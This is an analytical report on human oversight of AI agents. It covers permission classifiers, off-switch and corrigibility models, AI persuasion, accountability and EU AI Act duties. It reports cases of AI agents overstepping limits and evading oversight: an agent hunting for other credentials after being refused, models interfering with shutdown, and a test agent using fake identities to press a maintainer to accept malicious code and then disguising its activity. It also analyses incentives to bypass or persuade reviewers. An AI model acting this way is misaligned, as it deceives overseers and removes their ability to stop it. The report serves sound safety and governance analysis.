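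The 17 percent comes from 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. With a sample that small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

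The user may be poor at spotting a dangerous command among hundreds, but asking her has an advantage because she knows what she meant by "clean up", while the classifier has to infer it. Anthropic's testers lacked this advantage because the dangerous commands they saw had nothing to do with anything they wanted. The overlap figures may therefore understate what a user would add when the doubt is about her own wishes.

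Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked it with simulated dangerous actions, and the classifier's miss rate on those attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent after the changes. Anthropic had never seen some of these attacks, so the improvement didn't come only from fixing known examples. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that the automated check would become the default in most of its Claude apps for subscribers on several plans.

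Evidence from real use is harder to interpret. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the classifier. But a model graded the sessions, and users chose which mode to work in, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

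Trajectory Labs, an outside firm, made 720 attacks through planted instructions on Claude models running with the classifier, and none succeeded. This is little evidence that the classifier helped, because even without permission checks, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09 percent.

### One model judging another

Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This advice is hard to reconcile with a test in which people caught 13.6 percent of dangerous commands, unless the person is reviewing a few important actions carefully. Anthropic makes that distinction in its March account, where it concedes that switching to the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who already checks every action carefully.

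Another reason to want a person there is that the agent and the classifier may share blind spots, since both are language models, in this case from the same company. If a misleading name leads the agent to treat a shared database as a test copy, it may mislead the classifier too. Hiding the agent's explanation keeps its reasoning from reaching the classifier, but the classifier can still make the same mistake on its own. Choosing a model from another company may not solve this. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used a model from one family to check the work of models from another, and they warn that different families may still make similar errors.

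The classifier's results are consistent with this worry. It missed 17 percent of real actions that an agent had wrongly chosen, but only 5.7 percent of artificial data leaks, which didn't depend on an agent's misjudgement. The real cases may have been harder to catch, though. They also came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the test couldn't include errors that the agent, the employee and the later check all missed.

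Safeguards that work in different ways are less likely to fail on the same cases. For industrial plants, HSE recommends combining different technologies, such as an electronic control system and a mechanical relief valve. Hossain and colleagues' software offers something similar for agents by recording where each file's contents came from. When it also blocked any action that broke the user's rules or lacked enough evidence, the share of unsafe effects fell from 43.3 to 5.0 percent for one agent, which completed slightly fewer legitimate tasks. The software can still be wrong, but a persuasive file name won't change its record of which rows went into the file.

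### When people and AI systems work together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence on combining people with AI systems. It pools 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, the AI system alone and the two together. It reports the differences as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

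Combinations of people and AI systems did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 (95 percent confidence interval, 0.07 to 0.39). The result depended heavily on which was better alone. When people were better than the system, the combination beat people alone by 0.46. When the system was better, adding people made its results worse by 0.54.

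Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment in which adding people to an AI system lowered accuracy on one task and raised it on another. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the system 73 percent and the two together 69 percent. At classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81 percent of the time, the system 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the system.

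In more than 95 percent of the combinations, a person made the final decision and could replace a right answer with a wrong one. A reviewer who can only veto actions can't let through anything the classifier has blocked, so she can't increase the number of harmful actions that get through. She can wrongly refuse harmless actions, though, and her refusals add to the classifier's. If the classifier and the reviewer each stopped a different 5 percent of harmless actions, together they would stop 10 percent.

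*Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the overall loss from combining people with AI disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. Their later analysis of generative AI (Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026) found a loss again. It pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers, in which combinations beat people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that also included the system alone, combinations fell short of the better of the person and the system by 0.35. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some errors probably remain.

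The newer analysis also found better results when people and the system handled different parts of a task. The comparison was exploratory and can't show that dividing the work caused the improvement, but it is some evidence for giving an insurer's reviewers 300 selected claims rather than letting them second-guess all 10,000. The handover rule leads to the same arrangement, provided the reviewers are better than the system on the claims they receive.

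### Limiting the damage

All the safeguards so far depend on someone or something recognising a bad action. Others reduce the harm whether or not anyone recognises it. For example, a *bund* is a wall around a fuel tank that holds the contents if the tank leaks, whether the cause was a faulty sensor or an inattentive operator. In the handover rule, this kind of safeguard reduces *L*, the loss from an error, but not *p*, the chance of one. It therefore also protects against confident errors, which never reach a reviewer.

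| Safeguard | Example | What it doesn't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | The agent works on a copy of the server | Harm once someone applies its changes to the real one |
| Limited permissions | The system can pay no more than 200 euros per claim | Many small errors, and harm within the limit |
| Delay | Transfers wait 24 hours | Errors that nobody discovers in that time |
| Undo | Deleted files stay in a backup for 30 days | Leaked data, and losses noticed too late |

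A sandbox isolates the agent from anything it could damage. Anthropic describes this as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. For example, an agent can analyse logs inside a sandbox, but it has to leave the sandbox to delete them from the live server.

Limited permissions cap the harm, but the limit has to match the way errors accumulate. The person who submits 12 claims of 190 euros for one kitchen stays under a limit of 200 euros per claim. A further limit of 500 euros per household per month would stop the third claim. Limits also fail if the agent can get around them. In one example Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, an agent was refused access partway through a task and began searching the computer for other credentials.

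Delaying an action is useful only if somebody learns something in the meantime. If the insurer messages the policyholder about a payment to a new bank account, she has a day to say that the account isn't hers. Without the message, the payment just arrives a day later. The delay also makes an honest claimant with a wet floor wait longer for the money.

Being able to undo an agent's actions can reduce losses far more than having a person check them. Suppose one in 100 of an agent's deletions is wrong and each wrong one costs 5,000 euros, for an average loss of 50 euros per deletion. A reviewer who caught 13.6 percent of the wrong deletions would reduce that to about 43 euros. If a backup instead allowed recovery 95 percent of the time, with each recovery costing 50 euros in staff time, the average loss would fall to about 3 euros. Adding the reviewer would then save only another 40 cents per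 deletion, which may not cover the cost of the reviewer's time.

Dependent failure can also affect the backup. If the agent's account has permission to delete backups, one badly chosen command could delete both the files and the backup. The backup should therefore be under an account that the agent can't use.

None of this helps much when the harm comes from what someone else learns or does. A backup can't recall an email that sent customers' records to a stranger, and reversing a wrongful refusal six months later won't undo the damage from a leaking roof. For such actions, the insurer still needs someone or something to catch the error in time. A reviewer adds most when she has evidence that the other safeguards lack.

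## When a system has reason to defer to a person

A designer can use the handover rule to identify which cases a person should decide, and can enforce it with ordinary software. But a capable agent may find a way around that software, so it also matters whether asking the person is the better option by the agent's own calculation.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, model the problem as a game between a person and a robot, which can stand for any AI system. The robot's only aim is to do what is best for the person, but it isn't sure what that is. It has an action in mind and three options:

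- It can act without asking, which is worth *U* to the person. *U* may be positive or negative.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth zero.
- It can tell the person what it plans and wait. She then allows the action or switches the robot off.

Suppose the software agent is about to delete the old logs. The deletion is worth +10 to the user if these are the logs she meant and −10 if they aren't, and the agent estimates a 0.6 probability that they are. Deleting them without asking has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the user always answers correctly, asking first has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because she allows the right deletion and blocks the wrong one.

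Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that asking such a person is never worse than the better of the other two options. The gain from asking is

*Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] P(U < 0) }*

The first term is the benefit the robot would give up by switching itself off, and the second is the harm it would risk by acting. In the example they are 6 and 4, so asking gains 4. Neither term can be negative, and both are positive whenever good and bad outcomes are both possible.

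Deferring to the person works only because the person's choice gives the robot information about *U*. If lightning switched the robot off half the time, waiting to see whether it struck would be worth 1, half of what acting is worth.

### A person who makes mistakes

Suppose the user answers wrongly at a rate *e*, whether the deletion is right or wrong. Asking her is worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e*, which comes to 6 − 10*e*. That beats 2 only if she is wrong less than 40 percent of the time. This limit falls as the agent becomes more confident.

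| Agent's confidence that the deletion is right | Value of acting | Value of asking | Asking wins if the user's error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 − 10*e* | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 − 10*e* | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 − 10*e* | 5% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 − 10*e* | 1% |

In every row, the agent has reason to ask the user only if the user is wrong less often than the agent expects to be. An agent that is completely certain has no reason to ask anyone who ever makes a mistake.

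The agent bases this calculation on its own confidence, which may be unjustified. Suppose it is 95 percent confident that acting is right, the true probability is 60 percent, and the user errs 10 percent of the time. The agent calculates that acting is worth 9 and asking 8.5, so it acts. At the true probability, acting is worth 2 and asking 5. Current models are often this overconfident, so their own calculations are a poor reason to expect them to defer.

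A single error rate also combines a user's wrongful approvals with her wrongful refusals, and only the refusals give the agent a reason to bypass her. A user who approves everything blocks no bad deletions, but she blocks no good ones either, so the agent loses nothing by asking her. If the agent is 95 percent confident that a deletion is good, a user who catches half the bad deletions is worth asking only if she refuses fewer than about 2.6 percent of the good ones. A conscientious reviewer who objects readily may therefore give a confident system more reason to avoid her than a careless one does.

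Sometimes the system is right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler a big red off switch. They also model a person who errs mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's estimate of *U* follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ²*, the gain from asking becomes

*Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| P(C)*

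Here *π′* measures how quickly the person's chance of allowing an action rises as the action gets better, and *P(C)* is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is unsure and her choices closely follow the value of the action. The second is the value that would be lost if she made her corrections at random.

Designers can't solve the problem by making a system as unsure as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot with more doubt than the evidence justified was less useful to the person, and its usefulness fell further when the robot had more actions to choose from.

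### The price of obedience

A robot that always obeys people will repeat their mistakes. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives orders and decides whether to follow them. A self-driving car should give up control when its owner thinks it is going too fast in the snow, but it shouldn't let a child switch on manual driving by accident.

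Milli and colleagues compare a robot that follows every order with one that treats orders as evidence of what the person wants and does whatever seems best for her. If the person sometimes errs and the robot has a correct model of her, the robot that learns from her orders does better on average, but only by sometimes disobeying. As it learns more, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders that are best for her.

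The advantage can disappear if the robot's model of the person leaves out something she cares about. In simulations, such robots disobeyed more than they should have, and some did worse than a robot that followed every order. Adding irrelevant features to the model did much less harm. It made the robot more obedient, but the robot still did better than one that followed every order.

The insurer could run into the same problem. Suppose its system learns from reviewers' decisions, but its records have no field for why a claim was late. One reviewer pays late claims from people who were in hospital. Without that reason in the data, her payments look like random mistakes, so the system lowers its estimate of her reliability and gives her objections less weight.

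Milli and colleagues suggest a test for this. The robot obeys for a trial period, such as ten orders, and checks how many of them its own model would have led it to follow, considering each order separately. If the number is too low, it keeps obeying. In the simulations, the test helped robots whose models were missing features and did not harm the others. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually judge for themselves when to obey, but that for now they should err on the side of obedience.

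### When the system's model is wrong

Carey (2017) argues in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that these safeguards depend too much on programmers getting the system right. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, a robot learns a person's goals from that person's actions.

In Carey's example, a safe action is worth 1. A risky action is worth 2 in half of all cases and −50 in the other half, and only the person knows which applies. There is a 10 percent chance that a programmer's sign error has made the robot count the −50 outcome as +54. A robot with this error is still unsure which case it is in, but it rates the risky action higher in both, so nothing the person says can change its choice. If she orders it to shut down, it has no incentive to obey. The error therefore leads to the −50 outcome in 5 percent of all cases. Averaged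 over all cases, that is a loss of 2.5, which is more than the best possible gain of 2.

If a separate mechanism forces the robot to shut down on command, the person can order the safe action and stop the robot if it does something else. She then gets 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, for an average of 0.9.

The example shows that uncertainty gives a system a reason to defer only if the possibilities it considers include the right one. Carey also shows how a faulty system could pass Milli and colleagues' test. Suppose the claims system records "pay now" and "pay after an inspection" under the same code, and reviewers always choose the inspection. The system predicts the code correctly every time, so it passes the test and then pays everyone without an inspection.

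### What the person and the system each know

The off-switch game assumes that the person knows what the action is worth to her. In practice she often doesn't, because the system has information she lacks. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) finds that a system may then do best by sometimes avoiding shutdown, even if it shares the person's goals and she is perfectly rational.

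For example, the agent may have checked that a full backup of the logs exists. A user who doesn't know about the backup would sensibly refuse the deletion, and the agent couldn't infer from her refusal what she would want if she knew. The obvious remedy is to tell her. Garber and colleagues find that more communication never lowers the best result the two can achieve together, but a limited channel can make the agent defer less.

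The person may also know things that the system doesn't. *Human Control* (2023) sets out four conditions that together ensure that a system of this kind shuts down when it should. Two are that the person asks for a shutdown only when one is needed, and that the system knows everything the person has observed. Neither is realistic at the insurer, where a reviewer may stop a payment because of something the plumber told her on the phone.

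*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two further reasons why a system might not defer. It might not value learning, or it might value learning but be unsure that it would learn the person's actual preferences. Uncertainty about human wishes therefore can't guarantee that a system will defer, although these arguments don't show that real systems will resist shutdown.

### Choices that people can't rank

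*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) presents a version of the off-switch game in which the robot has to learn a person's preferences from data. The person first says which option she prefers in each of a series of pairs, and the robot uses her answers to estimate how much she values each option. It can then carry out its own proposal, leave things as they are, or let her choose. She is *boundedly rational*, which here means that she may pick the wrong option when two are close in value.

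Benavoli and colleagues prove that a robot which treats its estimates as exact never has a reason to defer to such a person. They ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot learned from 30 stated preferences, and it never deferred when it used only single best estimates. If asking has any downside, a robot with no uncertainty won't defer even to a person who never errs. Uncertainty is therefore necessary for deference, but it isn't sufficient, because an uncertain robot may still do better by bypassing a very poor judge.

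Some apparent errors arise because people are made to choose between options they can't rank. A reviewer may be unable to rank a payment of 3,000 euros today against a full repair in two months. If the software forces her to choose, she may pick the payment on Monday and the repair on Thursday. A robot that assumes she has a complete ranking will see her as unreliable and have less reason to defer to her. Benavoli and colleagues note that developers often train language models on forced choices like these. They recommend letting users say that they can't rank two options, and having the system represent people's competing values separately.

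Benavoli and colleagues propose a different remedy for stop orders. In an ordinary expected-value calculation, a stop order has finite weight, so a large enough gain from finishing the task can outweigh it. They would have the robot compare options first by whether they obey the order, and only then by how well they do the task, so no gain from the task could justify ignoring the order.

This would remove the robot's incentive to trade obedience for results. But the robot would still have to recognise a stop order and have the right priorities, and Benavoli and colleagues accept that these are hard to learn from preference data. A programmer's error in the priorities could be as dangerous as the sign error in Carey's example.

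### A stop that doesn't depend on the system's calculation

Carey concludes that a shutdown mechanism should be small and simple enough for someone to verify rigorously, and should work even if the rest of the system contains large errors. A stop button is meant for cases where the other safeguards have failed, so it is of little use if it works only when the system has the right goals and beliefs and trusts the person pressing it.

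For the software agent, such a mechanism could be a separate program that ends the agent's process and revokes its access to the server, without using any input from the language model. The agent's account must not be able to change that program.

A written instruction to accept shutdown is much weaker. Benavoli and colleagues describe an experiment in which several language models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with a shutdown to finish their tasks. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which developers use for standing orders, than when it was in the user's message. All three models now have successors, so the result is weak evidence of how often today's models would do this.

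Enforcing a person's decision will sometimes stop a good action. In the earlier example, the user errs 10 percent of the time and the agent is 95 percent confident. If that confidence is accurate, forcing the agent to ask lowers the expected value from 9 to 8.5. If the true figure is 60 percent, it raises the value from 2 to 5. Enforcement is therefore worthwhile if the chance that the agent is this overconfident is more than one in seven.

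The mechanism also has to remain in place while the agent works. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley (2024) asks how to design an agent that shuts down when somebody presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proves that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to influence whether anyone presses the button, even when doing so leaves them worse off.

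Carey examines two possible fixes, neither of which works reliably. If the robot gets a large reward for shutting down, even a robot that is working correctly will shut down and do nothing useful. If the reward exactly matches what the robot would have gained by carrying on, it has no reason to resist once someone can press the button, but even a slight advantage may be enough to make it avoid situations where someone can. The people running the robot therefore have to protect the stop mechanism from it as well as build the mechanism.

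### When the system can influence the answer

The robot in the off-switch game announces its plan and waits for the person's decision. A language model can also argue for its plan, and the user's decision may then depend more on the quality of the argument than on the value of the action.

Suppose the agent is 60 percent confident and the user would normally err 10 percent of the time, so that asking her is worth 5. If the agent argues so persuasively that she approves 90 percent of the right deletions and 80 percent of the wrong ones, asking is worth only 5.4 − 3.2 = 2.2, barely more than the value of not asking, which is 2. The agent still needs her approval for every deletion, and the log still records it.

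*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 people, that measured how persuasive recent models are. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed the policy by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI system about something non-political.

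The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of major international competitions, chose the topics, and were paid to prepare. The debaters moved people's ratings 8.3 points more than the control conversation did, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the various groups of human persuaders. This is worrying for anyone who relies on a reviewer's first instinct to refuse.

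The advantage seems to come from the amount of information the systems supply. They wrote an average of 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI system to replies of human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The limit also cut the checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12.

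Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with changes of opinion as accurate ones. People's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what it said was inaccurate.

The fourth experiment tested whether persuasion also changes what people do. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence over the control group, and an AI system raised it by about 21 pence.

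In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But the decline would not help a reviewer who has to decide within minutes, because the payment goes out while she is still persuaded.

These people were discussing political issues or a charity with a system instructed to persuade them. They weren't reviewing an agent's work and had no duty to look for errors. A claims reviewer with the plumber's invoice in front of her should be harder to mislead. The AI systems' advantage over human persuaders was also somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0. The experiments show that the systems can be very persuasive, but they didn't measure how often a trained reviewer would approve something harmful as a result.

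An insurer could still limit how much its system writes to reviewers, for example to 50 words and a list of the documents on file. This is a sensible precaution, but nobody has tested it on reviewers, and the limited AI system was still about as persuasive as the coached elite debaters. Reviewers are better protected by evidence that wasn't written by the system.

### Fake identities and a real maintainer

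*Incident Report* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, reports that an agent tried to manipulate a real reviewer. AISI staff set agents a cybersecurity challenge 122 times, using seven models. They gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to find out what the models could do.

In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code for a public software project and used fake identities it had created to press the project's maintainer to approve it. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence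 of real-world harm.

In the off-switch game, a system has a reason to defer because its goal is to benefit the person who decides. This agent's goal was to solve the challenge, so the maintainer's judgement was only an obstacle. The fake identities could also have made one agent's opinion look like agreement among several people. A reviewer who counted them as separate opinions would have trusted the code more without learning anything new about it.

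One refusal doesn't show how often maintainers would resist such pressure. AISI also warns against reading too much into the agents' behaviour. It can't yet say when the agents understood they were acting in the real world, and errors in some instructions led agents to believe no permitted solution existed. But agents also behaved this way in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI concedes that in several cases the margin was narrow, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

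AISI's staff could stop the agents without the agents' cooperation. On 28 July 2026 the security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and within an hour of the alert staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. The unsanctioned activity had been going on since 25 July because AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. AISI is now adding monitoring that can flag or block such actions as they happen, and tightening its controls on internet access.

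## Who answers for the outcome

If the maintainer in AISI's incident had accepted the agent's malicious code, the project's history would have shown that a human approved it. Anyone harmed by the code would probably have blamed the maintainer first, even though the agent had invented several people to press for that approval. A record of who approved an action makes it easy to find someone to blame, even if that person had little control over what went wrong.

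### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but here the person protects the system by taking the blame.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off a flow of cooling water, and the reactor shut itself down as designed. A relief valve then opened and stuck, so more water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps. More than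 a third of the reactor's core melted.

Less than two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. Elish accepts that the operators made it worse. But the press paid much less attention to the control room's designers, and to the managers who had known about the clogged pipe for weeks and kept the reactor running.

An insurer can put its reviewer in the same position by leaving the plumber's invoice off her screen. If she approves a wrong payment, the log records her name but not who designed the screen. Elish chose well-known accidents, so her cases don't show how often blame falls on the wrong person. The Tempe crash partly fits the pattern, because prosecutors charged only the operator although investigators also faulted Uber.

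Some reviewers risk blame whatever they do. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* describes social workers who use predictive software in child welfare. People blame them for ignoring the data if they overrule the software and a tragedy follows, and for enforcing its bias if they follow it and it discriminates.

### Green's argument against relying on oversight

Governments often let an agency use an algorithm on condition that a person oversees the algorithm's decisions. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policy documents, 23 of them laws or bills. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, and others require that officials be free to depart from its advice. The strictest require "meaningful" oversight, but none of these defines the term.

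Green argues that people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies require. They accept bad advice from algorithms, and when they overrule an algorithm, they are often wrong. In several parts of the United States, judges frequently rejected recommendations to release defendants before trial, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. But child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overruled many of their software's errors.

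Human oversight policies can also cause harm. A promise of human oversight makes a doubtful algorithm look safe, so an agency meets less resistance when it adopts one. If the algorithm then hurts someone, the agency's leaders and the vendor can blame the official who used it.

Green's main legal example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a score from COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending. The court required judges to keep their discretion, and it upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green calls this circular, because a score is useful only if it can change a sentence, and then it needs to be accurate, whatever discretion the judge has. The court's position is less contradictory than Green suggests, because a score that didn't change this sentence could still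 be useful in other cases. But Green is right that a judge's discretion doesn't make the score more accurate.

Green proposes that institutions justify a system before they use it:

1. The agency explains in writing why an algorithm is acceptable for this decision at all. Green would ban some uses, such as facial recognition by the police, however accurate the software became.
2. If people are going to oversee the algorithm, experiments must show that they can, and that it improves their decisions. The agency tests members of the public first, then the officials who will do the job.
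3. The agency publishes its case, and the public or an elected body decides whether to approve it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires its city council to approve surveillance technology in this way.
4. After approval, the agency keeps checking how officials use the algorithm, for example whether they overrule it more often for one racial group.

For the first step, Green compares how much discretion a decision needs with how far testing shows that the algorithm can be trusted.

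| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm is less trustworthy | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm used where research shows a benefit | Only people |
| Algorithm is more trustworthy | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm used where research shows a benefit |

Staff in one department of an insurer may need little discretion to check whether a leak began after the policy started, but a good deal to decide whether to excuse a late report from someone in hospital.

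The proposal puts the burden of proof on the new system but doesn't require the officials it would assist to pass the same test. If the officials are wrong on 4 percent of cases and the algorithm would be wrong on 2 percent, spending a year gathering evidence also harms people, because the higher error rate continues in the meantime. The approval step would be hard for a private insurer to adopt because it has no elected council, but it could easily adopt the testing step by planting errors in a trial queue before launch and checking whether its reviewers find them.

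### A wrongful arrest in Detroit

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, on suspicion of stealing from a shop. Facial recognition software had wrongly matched his photograph to an image from a security camera. Green describes his arrest as the first known in the United States to result from a false facial recognition match.

The New York Times reported that year that the match reached the detective on a sheet marked as an investigative lead, with a warning that it was not probable cause for an arrest. The police then showed a set of photographs to a security contractor, who picked out Williams. This second identification added little, because the contractor had seen the theft only on video and was comparing the same man's face with the same poor footage.

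The officers couldn't change how the software ranked its matches. But they could have looked for other evidence, such as where Williams was on the day of the theft, and they didn't have to seek his arrest. They had both a warning and the power to stop, which the operators at Three Mile Island largely lacked.

The three companies behind the system blamed the investigators. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work and said that facial recognition hadn't failed. The department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. In 2024 the city settled Williams's lawsuit for $300,000 and agreed to stop making arrests based only on a facial recognition match, or only on a match followed by a photo lineup.

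Green thinks the chief and the vendors were more responsible than the officers. In the US city with the largest share of Black residents, they introduced software known to be less accurate on Black faces. The chief had said it was wrong 96 percent of the time. At that rate, investigators have to reject 24 of every 25 matches. Research on the police in London suggests how hard that is. Officers there judged live facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were.

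Both the chief and Green have a point. The officers deserved some of the blame because they ignored a plain warning. But a department that gives its officers leads that are nearly always wrong, and doesn't require independent evidence before an arrest, should expect a wrongful arrest sooner or later.

### If no reviewer has to answer

Naming a reviewer risks unfair blame, but not naming one makes it easier for others to avoid responsibility. In Detroit the vendors blamed the users, and without a named officer the users could have blamed the software. Htin gives the usual argument for having a person there, that someone who will bear responsibility for a mistake has a reason to prevent it. A claimant also has no one to argue with if the insurer can say only that the model refused her claim.

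Green doesn't want algorithms to run alone either. It is better to match responsibility to control. A reviewer should answer for ignoring an invoice that was on her screen, but if the invoice was missing from the screen, the director who approved that screen should answer for the omission. A company can also owe compensation when no employee was personally at fault, so a claimant can have a remedy even if nobody signed the decision.

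Htin connects this to negligence law through the Learned Hand formula, named after an American judge. A party is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden *B* is less than the probability of harm *P* times the loss *L*:

*B < PL*

The handover rule makes the same comparison, with *c* as the burden and *p − h* as the reduction in the chance of an error. Suppose a reviewer errs on 3.8 percent of 5,000-euro claims without the invoice and on 1 percent with it. Showing her the invoice avoids an expected loss of 140 euros per claim. If showing it costs the insurer one euro, the negligent choice is the insurer's decision to design the screen without it.

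Htin would require companies that use AI to design the reviewer's job around what people can do, and to train reviewers on the system's failures. If a system caused harm that nobody could explain, courts would presume its developer negligent unless the developer could show that it had followed a recognised standard. This would help victims who can't inspect the model. But if courts accepted the developer's documents without asking whether the safeguards had worked, paperwork could replace the nominal reviewer as a formality.

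### The AI Act's oversight duties

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems, including many used in employment, education, credit and the courts. It divides the duties between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it.

The provider's duty is in the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the amended text. People must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable them to:

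- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

For remote biometric identification, which includes facial recognition at a distance, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national lawmakers can exempt police and border authorities if they consider this requirement disproportionate, so it might not apply to a case like the one in Detroit.

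The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These requirements overlap with Sterz and colleagues' conditions for an effective reviewer, but Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of errors that the reviewer must catch. Being aware of automation bias also doesn't prevent it. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians read knee scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5 percent of the errors they made with AI assistance.

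These duties don't apply yet. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

| High-risk systems | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems listed in Annex III, such as those for recruitment or credit scoring | 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026 |
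| Systems built into products under EU safety law, listed in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

Systems intended for public authorities also come under a separate transition rule, Article 111(2), as FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes.

A company might try to avoid the high-risk rules by adding a reviewer. Article 6(3) exempts an Annex III system that poses no significant risk, for example because it doesn't materially influence a decision. The company could argue that the reviewer makes the decision. According to Bauer, the Commission's draft guidelines reject this argument if the reviewer can't overturn the output in practice. The draft was open for consultation until 23 June 2026. Even a reviewer who can overturn the output may not always take a system out of the high-risk class.

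The insurer in the burst pipe example may be outside these rules, because Annex III covers insurance only for risk assessment and pricing in life and health policies. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* nevertheless contrasts systems that route insurance claims with simple chatbots, and advises companies to keep an approved note of why a system is or isn't high-risk.

### When a score is the decision

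The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already applies to the insurer. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing to pay for a leaking roof would probably qualify.

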